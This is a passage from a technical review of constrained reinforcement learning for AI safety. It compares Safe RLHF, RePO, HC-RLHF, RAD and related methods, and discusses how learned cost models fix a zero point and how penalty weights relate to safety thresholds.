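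InferenceGuard leaves the language model's weights alone and controls which of its samples become the response:

1. The model writes several short continuations of the text so far.
2. A small network reads the model's internal activations and the remaining budget. It predicts whether the budget will last until the end and how good the finished response will be.
3. Continuations that seem likely to overspend receive a large penalty, and the system keeps the ones with the best scores.
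4. The process repeats until the response is complete.

Choosing among samples suits the almost-sure constraint better than training does, because the system can reject a harmful sample outright. InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within a budget of 10 with Alpaca-7B, and 100% with Beaver-v3, the final Safe RLHF model. Beaver-v3 was already fairly safe, so the result for Alpaca-7B is the better test. The proof assumes that an ideal policy exists and that the system finds it. In practice, InferenceGuard examines a limited number of samples, and if they all exceed the budget, it has no safe response to choose.

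The assumption that costs are non-negative is harder to carry over to language models. Ji and colleagues consider it natural, since violations incur a penalty, but they took their safety cost from Dai and colleagues' cost model, which gives harmless text negative scores. Unless these scores are clipped at zero, harmless text adds to the budget and can offset harmful text later on, which would be safety compensation within a single response.

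The remaining budget is also less informative for a language model than for a robot. A robot's sensors do not show how often it has been in a hazard zone, but a language model's state contains everything written so far. Anyone with that text, the cost model and the initial budget can calculate what is left. Giving the remaining budget to the small network therefore saves a calculation but adds no new information.

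### Penalising only harmful responses

Peng and colleagues deal with signed costs directly. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with max(0, C(x, y)), so that harmless responses all count as zero. Leaving aside the KL penalty, it maximises:

E[ R(x, y) − λ max(0, C(x, y)) ]

Rectifying the costs of −4 and +3 in the example raises their average to +1.5, which violates the constraint. Markov's inequality also applies again, so if the rectified cost averages 0.05, at most 5% of responses can have a cost of 1 or more.

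In each batch, RePO trains on helpfulness alone when a response is harmless and on a mixture of reward and cost when it is harmful. The penalty weight λ grows in proportion to the average rectified cost. Since that average is never negative, λ cannot fall, so Peng and colleagues do not regard it as a true Lagrange multiplier. They also cap it to keep training manageable.

They prove that the uncapped problem is equivalent to requiring a cost of at most 0 for every response to every prompt in the training distribution. This holds for the ideal solution, but the actual algorithm has a cap and trains on only a sample of responses, so it gives no guarantee for any particular response or for other kinds of prompt. The theorem also limits the cost model's score, not harm itself. A response that scores −0.1 counts as completely safe, which leaves no margin for errors in the cost model.

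The results on two starting models were:

| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

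Both judges rated RePO safer in both cases, and it did not make the models less helpful. This fits RePO's design, which gives no reward for making an already harmless response safer. GPT-4 rated far more responses as harmful than the cost model did, but it judged a largely different set of prompts, so disagreement between the judges does not explain the whole gap.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rectified cost, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. RePO also has a penalty weight that cannot fall, and the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B was a model that Dai and colleagues had released, not one trained alongside RePO. With Llama 3.2-3B, RePO's average cost was also much lower. Some of the improvement may therefore come from stronger overall pressure towards safety and not from preventing compensation.

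### More certainty about the average

Another weakness of Safe RLHF is that it only estimates the average. A model can meet the limit on the responses seen in training and exceed it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF, which sets some prompts aside and tests the trained model on them. From the m held-out costs, it calculates an upper bound on the true average:

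upper bound = sample mean + t × (standard deviation / √m)

The factor t depends on how much risk of error the user accepts. For a 10% risk and a large sample, it is about 1.28. The algorithm releases the model only if the upper bound is within the threshold, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". During training, it also adds a safety margin to the average cost to make the model more likely to pass.

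The algorithm has at most a 10% chance, or whatever risk its user has chosen, of releasing a model whose true average cost is over the threshold. This guarantee holds for new prompts from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it can weaken if people change how they phrase requests, for example to avoid detection.

HC-RLHF does not address safety compensation. Suppose the model with costs of −4 and +3 is tested on 4,000 prompts. Its mean cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 3.5, so the upper bound on the mean is about −0.43. The model passes easily even though half of its responses are harmful.

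The threshold is also harder to interpret in this case. Dai and colleagues used safety labels to place the boundary between safe and unsafe responses at zero, but Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons between responses. Comparisons determine the differences between scores but not where zero lies, so an average below zero does not by itself mean that typical responses are harmless.

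In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an accepted risk of 10%, every model that HC-RLHF released met the threshold on a large separate dataset. A method that failed 10% of the time would pass all 30 trials only about 4% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence that HC-RLHF kept the risk below 10% in this setting. The researchers also trained Llama 3.2-3B once with each method at thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while ordinary Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. One run per threshold cannot show how often either method would succeed, but Safe RLHF's two misses show that setting a strict limit on the average does not guarantee that the model will meet it.

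### Comparing whole distributions

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, try to control more than the average cost without requiring every response to be safe. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), sorts the costs of the new model's responses from lowest to highest, does the same for the reference model, and compares the two lists position by position. If the new model's cost is no higher at any position, its distribution is better in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Its median response is then at least as safe as the reference model's median response, and its worst 1% of responses are at least as safe as the reference model's worst 1%.

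Write Q(q) for the new model's cost at position q, where q runs from 0 for the safest response to 1 for the most harmful, and Q₀(q) for the reference model's cost. RAD requires a total improvement of at least κ:

∫ w(q) max(0, Q₀(q) − Q(q)) dq ≥ κ

The weights w(q) determine which positions matter. Equal weights cover the whole distribution, while CVaR weights cover only the most harmful end.

This formula adds up the positions where the new model is better and ignores those where it is worse. Suppose half of the reference model's responses cost −1 and half cost +2. The model with costs of −4 and +3 is better by 3 points in the lower half and worse by 1 in the upper half. With equal weights, its total improvement is 1.5, which satisfies κ = 1 even though its harmful responses have become more harmful. With all the weight on the upper half, the improvement is zero and the model fails.

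Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted average cost falls by at least κ, minus any deterioration that the formula leaves out. A reduction of at least κ is therefore guaranteed only if the new model is not worse at any position with nonzero weight. They report that the deterioration usually shrinks towards zero as training converges.

Even then, the guarantee is relative to the reference model and applies to the cost model's scores over the training distribution of prompts, not to each prompt separately. If the new model became harmful on one prompt and safe on another equally common one, the sorted list could stay the same.

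The tests of RAD used a 3-billion-parameter model with three random seeds per setting. The cost model classified 55% of the starting model's responses as safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF, 92% after RAD with equal weights and 97% after RAD with CVaR weights. It makes sense that equal weights brought no gain over Safe RLHF, because when no position gets worse, the total improvement equals the fall in average cost, and Safe RLHF already limits average cost. The benefit came from giving more weight to the harmful end of the distribution. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and a lower win rate under the reward model.

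The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and not used in training. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, with the rest tied. That difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. A version that gives gradually more weight to more harmful responses did better. It was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 30.4% of prompts and more harmful on 20.7%.

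## Where the cost signal comes from

A constraint can only be as reliable as the cost signal, whether it limits the average cost, the worst costs or every cost. Safety Gym computes the cost with a few lines of its designers' code, while Safe RLHF uses a neural network that learned from crowdworkers' judgements and sometimes gets a response wrong.

### Exact reports of an imperfect definition

A simulator stores the position of every object, so its code can compute the cost of a step by checking whether the robot is inside a circle that marks a hazard zone or is touching something it should avoid. This check is always right about whether the defined event happened. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, the environment usually supplies the cost along with the reward in safe reinforcement learning.

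The definition of cost can still be wrong. Safety Gym's level 1 Goal task contains a vase and its level 1 Push task contains a pillar, but Ray and colleagues set no penalty for hitting either. A robot that knocks into the vase on every trip can therefore have a cost of zero and count as perfectly safe. Ray and colleagues omitted these penalties deliberately, but a designer who forgot the vase would get the same result and no warning.

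A simulator applies its definition of cost without mistakes, but the definition itself can still be wrong. A learned cost model can have both problems. In Safe RLHF, the 14 harm categories may omit a kind of harm, and the network may misjudge a response that the categories clearly cover.

### Comparisons do not set a zero point

The standard way to turn people's comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. For a cost model C, a prompt x and two responses, it gives:

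P(y₁ is more harmful than y₂) = σ( C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Now add an amount k(x) to every score, where k can differ between prompts but is the same for all responses to one prompt. The difference between two scores becomes:

[ C(x, y₁) + k(x) ] − [ C(x, y₂) + k(x) ] = C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)

Adding the same number to every cost leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the original and shifted costs cannot be distinguished using any amount of comparison data. Suppose two answers to a question about picking locks have costs of 1 and −2. The model then predicts that 95% of people will find the first more harmful. Costs of 11 and 8 give the same prediction, and so do −9 and −12.

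The average cost does change, by the average of k(x), so the same language model could pass or fail a threshold of 0 depending on an amount that the data cannot determine. Checking the zero point on a few prompts would not help with the others, because k can differ for each prompt.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) uses the same cancellation. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons between responses without a separate reward model. The derivation of DPO contains a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute. This sum depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the method compares two responses to the same prompt.

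Adding k(x) to the costs also does not change which policy is best when the penalty λ is fixed, because it lowers every policy's objective by the same amount, λ times the average of k(x). Only the multiplier update needs costs with a meaningful zero, because it compares the average cost with a threshold.

### The imaginary borderline response

Dai and colleagues fixed the zero point with the safe/unsafe labels that crowdworkers gave to each response. The method works as follows:

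1. Each label becomes a number s, which is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one.
2. For every prompt, the researchers imagine a response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. They define its cost as 0.
3. A "harmful" label now counts as a comparison in which the response was worse than y₀. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this has probability σ(C(x, y) − 0), or simply σ(C(x, y)). A "harmless" label has probability σ(−C(x, y)).
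4. The cost model learns from the real comparisons and the imaginary ones together.

For a pair in which y_w is the more harmful response and y_l the less harmful one, the loss is:

−log σ( C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l) ) − log σ( s_w C(x, y_w) ) − log σ( s_l C(x, y_l) )

Nobody has to write the borderline response, because the formula uses only its cost, which is 0. The loss now penalizes shifting all the scores. If a harmful response has a cost of 1, the model gives its label a probability of 73%. Subtracting 3 from every score would reduce that probability to 12% and raise the loss on that label from 0.31 to 2.13.

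In the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues also added a small penalty proportional to the square of each score. Without labels, this penalty would still fix a zero point, but not a useful one. For a given difference between the two scores in a pair, the penalty is smallest when they lie equally far on either side of zero, so the milder of two bomb recipes would be scored as harmless.

The comparisons matter as well as the labels. When Dai and colleagues used the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, the resulting model's harmlessness improved much less. They explain that comparisons provide the direction in which to improve. A classifier only has to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, so its training doesn't make it score a vague threat lower than a detailed plan. This was a single experiment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Without the labels, there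 would have been no usable threshold, and the method would have become a fixed penalty.

### How accurate the cost model was

Dai and colleagues tested the cost model from each round. For evaluation only, they also trained a "unified" model on a balanced mix of data from all three rounds.

| Test accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two responses is more harmful | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
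| Whether a response is safe or harmful | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

Disagreement among the crowdworkers suggests that the cost models' ranking accuracy of about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, was not far from the best possible on these labels. The workers agreed with each other on only 66.53% of safety comparisons. If each worker gives the majority's answer independently, with the same probability p on every pair, two workers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 66.53% when p is about 79%. Even a perfect predictor of the majority's view would then match a single worker's answer only about 79% of the time. This estimate is rough because real pairs vary in difficulty.

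By the same calculation, the 61.65% agreement on a single overall preference would put the ceiling for predicting that preference at about 74%.

The classification figures are harder to interpret because the data changed between rounds. Roughly half of the responses in the labelled pairs were harmful in the first round, but only about 12% were by the third. If the third-round test data had the same mix, a model that called every response harmless would have been right about 88% of the time, compared with 85.88% for the actual cost model. The cost model's overall accuracy is therefore little evidence of how many harmful responses it caught. The remaining harmful responses were probably also subtler, since two rounds of training had removed the obvious ones.

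### What the threshold measures

Counting is enough to check a limit of 25 unsafe steps, but not a threshold of −3. The safety labels still give individual scores some meaning. Du and colleagues treat σ(C) as the probability that a person would call the response unsafe, so a cost of 0 means 50% and a cost of −3 means about 5%. The average cost can't be converted to a probability this way. If half of the responses have a cost of −9 and half have a cost of +3, the average is −3, yet people would call about 48% of them unsafe.

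In the theoretical version of their method, Du and colleagues estimate the cost directly from people's judgements. They collect several safe/unsafe judgements of each sampled response, take the share p that are "unsafe", and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). If two out of ten judgements are "unsafe", the cost is −1.39. If all ten agree, the cost is plus infinity for "unsafe" and minus infinity for "safe". Averaging the shares themselves would avoid infinite values and give a limit that anyone could check, such as "at most 2% of judgements may be unsafe".

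Collecting judgements during training was too expensive, so in practice Du and colleagues used the unified cost model from Safe RLHF. They tried four thresholds and chose 1.495 because it gave "a good helpfulness-harmlessness trade-off". A different network, the cost model from the first round of Safe RLHF, then scored the results:

| Threshold | Average cost afterwards | Average reward afterwards |
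|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

The chosen threshold, 1.495, is on the harmful side of zero. If σ(C) is the probability of an "unsafe" label, a response with a cost of 1.495 has an 82% chance of getting one. Raising the threshold from 1.495 to 1.5 increased the reward by almost 6 points. Training lasted only 20 steps and the table has one result per threshold, so chance may explain much of that increase. Still, nobody could have derived 1.495 from a safety requirement.

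Using a learned score as the cost weakens one of the main arguments for constraints. Ray and colleagues objected to fixed penalties because a designer cannot tell which penalty will meet a safety requirement without running the training. If the penalty is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A constraint was supposed to let the designer state a limit directly. With a learned score, the designer has to find that limit by trial and error too.

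They also argued, more convincingly, that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A threshold can express this, unlike a fixed penalty. For a language model, a threshold works as long as the cost model's zero point is roughly where people start to call responses harmful. Developers can recover some of the threshold's lost meaning by training at several thresholds, having people label a sample of responses from each model, and choosing by the measured rate of harm. They can audit the result, but they have to pay for new labels whenever the cost model changes.

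### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues responded to the objection that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. They argued that people can teach a system its costs, and that a learned prohibition, such as "do not hit people", should transfer between tasks better than a learned reward. They also argued that dividing a specification into "do"s and "don't"s reflects real structure in the problem, and that learning algorithms with such structure built in tend to need less data. They offered no experiments to support these claims, but later researchers have tested them.

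### Robots with a learned cost

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) ran the most informative test of whether people's judgements can supply the cost by applying Safe RLHF's method to robots. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, they trained robots in Safety-Gymnasium on a cost learned from comparisons and safe/unsafe labels for whole episodes. The simulator also recorded the true cost, so they could measure exactly how far the learned constraint was from the real one, which is impossible with a language model.

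They compared PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost, the same algorithm with a Safe RLHF-style cost model, and two other methods of learning the cost. RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback) comes from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), and PbCRL (Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning) is their own. The table gives averages over five seeds:

| Task and limit | True cost: return / cost | Safe RLHF style: return / cost | RLSF: return / cost | PbCRL: return / cost |
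|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.50 / 20.70 | 24.26 / 26.97 | 5.78 / 8.20 | 23.41 / 18.50 |
| Push, 35 | 4.77 / 36.17 | 4.09 / 41.85 | 1.07 / 20.05 | 3.20 / 34.86 |
| Button, 40 | 8.96 / 38.25 | 9.01 / 50.78 | −2.01 / 4.26 | 8.73 / 37.51 |

With the Safe RLHF-style cost model, the robots exceeded the real limit by roughly 20% to 35%, even though training had stabilized as if the constraint held. The method assumes noise-free labels, so careless annotation does not explain the excess.

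Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the distribution of the learned scores. One collision often leads to several more, so a few episodes have very high true costs. The cost model only has to rank episodes correctly and put them on the right side of zero, and it can do both while badly underestimating the worst ones. Suppose 80 episodes cost 5 each and 20 cost 100 each. The true average is 24, above a limit of 20. A cost model that scores the safe episodes −2 and the unsafe ones +4 ranks and classifies them all correctly, but its average score is −0.8, so the constraint appears to hold.

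This explanation fits the results on three running and walking tasks, where such chains of accidents are less likely and the Safe RLHF-style method ended within the margin of error of the limit. The explanation also implies that good accuracy figures are not enough for a constraint on the average, because the average depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order.

PbCRL changes the loss for unsafe episodes from −log σ(C) to −log σ(C − δ), where δ is a positive number that Li and colleagues call the upper bound of a dead zone. The loss is now small only when an unsafe episode's score C is well above δ, so training pushes the score higher. The researchers prove that unsafe episodes get higher scores than under the original loss, but not that the scores match the true costs, which depends on δ. A value of 0.1 helped only slightly, 1 worked best, and 2 made the robots too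 cautious. They could check these values against the simulator's true costs, but nobody training a language model could do the same.

Another part of the method would be easier to copy. During training, Li and colleagues collect a few new labels and adjust δ to bring the share of episodes that the cost model classes as unsafe closer to the share labeled unsafe. On the Goal task, the average true cost was 22.70 when the cost model learned only from data collected in advance, and 18.50 with the new labels. Safe RLHF also used new labels in every round, which makes sense because the policy's behavior changes as it learns.

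A small test on language models gave a similar result. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-1B on the Safe RLHF data, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. PbCRL had a win rate of 82.1% for harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, although the two methods had almost the same average cost (−3.03 and −2.97). The researchers call these experiments preliminary.

RLSF errs in the other direction. It shows a person a whole trajectory, divides it into segments and asks whether each one is safe. The method aims to give every state a cost of 0 or 1, but a person who calls a segment unsafe does not say which state made it unsafe. It therefore treats the feedback as noisy labels for individual states. In Li and colleagues' tests, the robots became so cautious that they did very little useful work, probably because the learned cost marked too many states as unsafe.

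*TraCeS* (2025) addresses a harder version of the same problem. People label only whole trajectories, and the method has to learn how much each time step contributed to the violation. Similarly, a label for a whole chatbot response does not show which sentence made it harmful.

People's judgements can supply a cost for robots, as Ray and colleagues expected. But using them raises difficulties that did not appear in Safety Gym, where the cost is exact.

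### Do learned prohibitions transfer?

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from inverse constraint learning, which infers prohibitions from an expert's behavior. If a driver goes around a field when driving across it would be shorter, the field is probably off limits. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this idea into an algorithm for learning constraints that several tasks share. Given safe demonstrations, the task's objective and a model of how the system moves, the algorithm samples trajectories that would have outperformed the demonstrator's and treats them as unsafe.

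*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested whether constraints learned from a simulated "ant" robot would transfer to two other robots. The first was the same ant with two legs disabled, and the second was a simple point robot rewarded instead for moving in a circle. Both reached expert-level performance with the learned constraints. Constraints from two competing methods prohibited too much, and robots that used them earned less reward than a robot that ignored constraints.

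Constraints learned from demonstrations risk prohibiting too much, because an expert leaves many harmless things undone. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) reduces this risk by using demonstrations of several tasks. A path the expert never needs in one task may turn out to be acceptable in another.

Transfer has also worked on a physical robot. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits what it learns from demonstrations into a reward for the task and a penalty for breaking the constraint, then reuses the penalty. The tests included a robot arm that carried trays and followed walls. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the split depends on task features that the designer defines in advance, so the designer still has to do some of the specification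 work.

These results show that learned constraints can transfer, but Ray and colleagues conjectured that they transfer better than learned rewards. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing that. It compares learning a separate cost with learning a correction to the reward that makes the expert's behavior optimal. The correction needs less data, but it may fail to keep the agent safe in a new environment, and a separate cost transfers better. This supports the conjecture about transfer but goes against the idea that separate costs are also easier to learn.

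*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) identifies a limit on how well learned constraints transfer between machines. An expert avoids accidents and also every situation in which an accident has become unavoidable, so a constraint learned from the expert covers all of these situations. Control engineers call this set a backward reachable tube, and its size depends on the machine. Near a cliff, a heavy truck may be unable to stop at a distance where a light car still could. A constraint learned from the truck would make the car needlessly cautious, and one learned from the car would not protect the truck. Even a rule as general as "do not hit people" could transfer badly if it is learned this way.

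Transferring a cost model to new tasks is probably harder for language models than for robots. A collision is the same event whatever the robot is building, but the same paragraph about drug doses can help a nurse and endanger someone in a crisis. A language model's cost model therefore has to score each response together with its prompt, and it can score responses wrongly when the prompt is of an unfamiliar kind.

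### Rules, programs and AI judges

Some costs for text can be measured as exactly as costs in a simulator. Du and colleagues mention language models for education, which may have to avoid certain words because of laws or because a course has not covered them yet. A program can check every response against a list of these words. A limit of one violation per thousand responses would be as easy to audit as a limit of 25 unsafe steps in a simulator. Like a simulator's cost, though, the check would miss some harms, because a response can cause harm without using any word on the list.

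*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) compares an exact cost with a learned one in a text environment. The agent moves around a grid of 25 rooms, reads descriptions such as "You are in room (2, 1)", and has to reach a goal without entering a danger zone. The exact cost is hand-coded to be high for any move into the danger zone and low for all others. The learned cost comes from examples of safe and unsafe routes.

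With DistilBERT, a small language model, the learned cost led to zero violations, but the agent safely reached the goal only 20% of the time. With the hand-coded cost, it succeeded 90% of the time and averaged 0.08 violations per episode. The reported spread for the learned cost is exactly what would result if two of the ten trials always succeeded and the other eight never did. Zero violations may therefore mean little more than that most of the agents made no progress toward the goal. A likely reason is that the training method treats every move in an unsafe example as a violation, including the harmless moves before the danger zone, so it has the same problem as RLSF in identifying which moves were unsafe.

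All three ways of producing a cost now exist in both fields:

| Source of the cost | With robots | With text |
|---|---|---|
| A program that checks for a defined event | Safety Gym's hazard zones | Chua and colleagues' hand-coded danger zone |
| A network that learns from comparisons and labels | Li and colleagues' navigation tasks | Safe RLHF |
| Inference from examples of behavior | Inverse constraint learning | Chua and colleagues' learned cost |

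A lesson from Safety Gym is therefore more likely to hold for a chatbot with a programmed check than for a robot whose cost comes from human labels.

Written rules fall somewhere in between. Chua and colleagues describe a mapping that turns a rule such as "Do not reveal private data" into a cost function, although their experiment learned its cost from examples instead. A language model could provide such a mapping by judging whether a response breaks the rule. Its verdict would be an indicator cost (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise), so a limit on the average cost would be a limit on the share of violations, which is much easier to understand than a limit of −3.

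The judge is still a trained model that can be wrong. A language model could meet its limit according to one judge and break it according to another, as the gap between GPT-4's ratings and the cost model's in Peng and colleagues' tests suggests. Developers would have to compare the judge's verdicts with people's, as they would for any cost model. Written rules at least make disagreements easier to settle, because people can check the response against the rule and decide which verdict is right.

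## Is an adaptive constraint better than a fixed penalty?

A fixed penalty is the simplest way to use a cost signal, whether the cost comes from a simulator or a learned model. The designer chooses the weight λ before training, whereas a constrained method keeps adjusting it during training. Adjusting λ complicates training, so it is worthwhile only if it achieves something that a well-chosen fixed weight cannot.

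### The case against fixed penalties

The right penalty weight is hard to know in advance, and a plain penalty ignores the saturation point. In 2019, Ray and colleagues gave a third reason to prefer constraints, which is that a fixed weight does not make training itself safe. Even if the trained robot avoids hazards, it may run into many of them while it learns.

Experiments with simulated robots confirm that the right penalty weight is hard to guess. The weight sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of cost, so the right value depends on the units of both and on how much reward the agent has to give up to be safe. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed weights between 0.3 and 1,000 on five control tasks to find the highest one that kept the average return above 75% of its unpenalised level. That weight was 1 on one task, 10 on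 two and 30 on the other two.

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained robots on four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a wide range of fixed penalty weights. The weight that brought the average cost down to the limit of 25 differed from task to task, and higher weights reduced the return. The researchers found no general rule for guessing the right weight.

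The right penalty weight is no easier to guess for a language model than for a robot. If a new cost model produced scores twice as large, the right weight would halve. Safe RLHF trained a new cost model in each of its three rounds, so a weight that suited one round could have been wrong for the next.

Adaptive multipliers also have settings to choose. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the software library that Spoor and colleagues used, warns that users often have to set the multiplier's starting value and learning rate by hand. If either is too large, the reward may suffer; otherwise, the agent may violate the constraint. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the adaptive multiplier also needed a ceiling, which came from the sweep of fixed weights. Still, these settings mostly affect how λ approaches a suitable value, whereas a fixed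 weight has to be that value from the start.

### The weight that matches a constraint

Suppose a designer trains a policy with an adaptive multiplier λ, which settles at λ*. The designer could then retrain from scratch with λ fixed at λ*. Duality theory describes when the fixed penalty and the constraint have the same optimum.

For any policy that meets the limit, C(π) − d is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) is at least as large as the reward R(π). The highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the reward that a policy within the limit can earn. Each weight λ gives a bound, and λ* gives the lowest. The duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best reward within the limit. If the gap is zero, the best policy within the limit also maximises R(π) − λ*C(π), which is the objective of ordinary reinforcement learning with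 a fixed penalty.

According to Spoor and colleagues, Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that constrained reinforcement learning problems have no duality gap, provided at least one policy stays strictly below the threshold. This makes sense because a robot can mix policies. If it tosses a coin before each episode to choose between a reckless policy and a careful one, its average reward and average cost lie halfway between theirs. The set of achievable rewards and costs therefore has no dents, and a constrained optimum could lack a matching penalty weight only if it lay in a dent.

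Even without a duality gap, training with the fixed weight λ* may not find the constrained optimum. Suppose a language model has three possible responses to a risky question, and the threshold is 0:

| Response | Reward r | Cost c |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −2 |
| Careful answer | 2 | −0.5 |
| Harmful answer | 3 | 3 |

Without a KL penalty, the best policy within the limit gives the harmful answer one time in seven and the careful answer otherwise, for an average cost of 0 and an average reward of 2.14. No fixed weight singles out this mixture. At the matching weight of 2/7 (about 0.286), both answers have a penalised reward of 2.14, so always giving the harmful answer scores as well as the mixture. The harmful answer scores higher at a weight of 0.28, and the careful answer does at 0.30. An adaptive multiplier can keep the average cost near the limit because it reacts to the measured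 cost, although λ and the policy may swing back and forth.

### The KL penalty removes the ties

Language-model training usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, and this gives every weight exactly one best policy. For a single prompt, with λ held fixed, the quantity to maximise is:

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − λc(y) ] − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

The sums run over all possible responses y, and π₀ is the reference model. Moving the reward and cost inside the logarithm gives:

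−β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / ( π₀(y) exp( (r(y) − λc(y)) / β ) ) ]

The terms π₀(y) exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) do not generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum Z turns them into a probability distribution, π_λ:

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) exp( (r(y) − λc(y)) / β ) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_λ. Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π_λ and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π_λ. Under π_λ, each response's probability is its original probability times an exponential factor that rises with reward and falls with cost, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

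If the reference model gives each of the three responses the same probability and β is 1, the best policies for several weights are:

| Weight λ | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 25.9% | 70.5% | 2.64 | 1.92 |
| 0.56 | 18.6% | 59.1% | 22.3% | 1.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 35.9% | 59.2% | 4.9% | 1.33 | −0.87 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.1% | 0.54 | −1.59 |

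At the constrained optimum, λ* is about 0.56, and the policy still gives the harmful answer about 22% of the time because the negative costs of the other two responses offset its cost. This is another example of safety compensation, and it occurs even though the policy solves the constrained problem exactly.

A higher λ lowers the average cost as long as the possible responses differ in cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows that a small increase in λ lowers the average cost by that increase times the variance of the cost, divided by β, the weight of the KL penalty. A fixed λ is therefore harder to choose when the KL penalty is weak, because the average cost is more sensitive to it. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.45 reduces the share of harmful answers from 49% to 31% when β is 1, and from 78% to 0.3% when β is 0.1.

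### Solving for the weight before training

Because the formula for π_λ contains only the reference model's probabilities and the two scores, λ* can be estimated before any training:

1. The reference model writes several responses to each of a few hundred or more prompts, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. For a candidate λ, each response gets a weight of exp((r − λc)/β), divided by the total for its prompt. The weighted average of the costs estimates what the best policy for that λ would cost.
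3. If the estimate is above the threshold, λ goes up, and if it is below, λ goes down, but never below zero. A simple search finds the right value.
4. The language model trains once with this λ as a fixed penalty.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced this two-stage approach. It weakens the objection that nobody can convert a requirement into a weight without running the training. With a KL penalty, developers can estimate in advance the weight that matches a given threshold on the average cost, though they still have to choose the threshold.

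The estimate can also be inaccurate. If β is 0.1, a response whose penalised reward is one point higher gets about 22,000 times as much weight, so a few of the highest-scoring samples can determine it. A harmful response that the reference model rarely writes may be missing from the samples, even if training would make it common.

Neural networks introduce another source of error, because they cannot represent every policy exactly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, measure this limitation with a number ν, which describes how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. They prove that the duality gap for the network is at most:

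(M + β + Mλ) ν

Here M is the largest absolute value of the reward or the constraint score, and λ is the best weight for a slightly stricter version of the problem. If the network finds the best policy it can represent for the weight λ*, its average safety score differs from that of the true optimum by at most:

√( 2L (M + β + Mλ*) ν )

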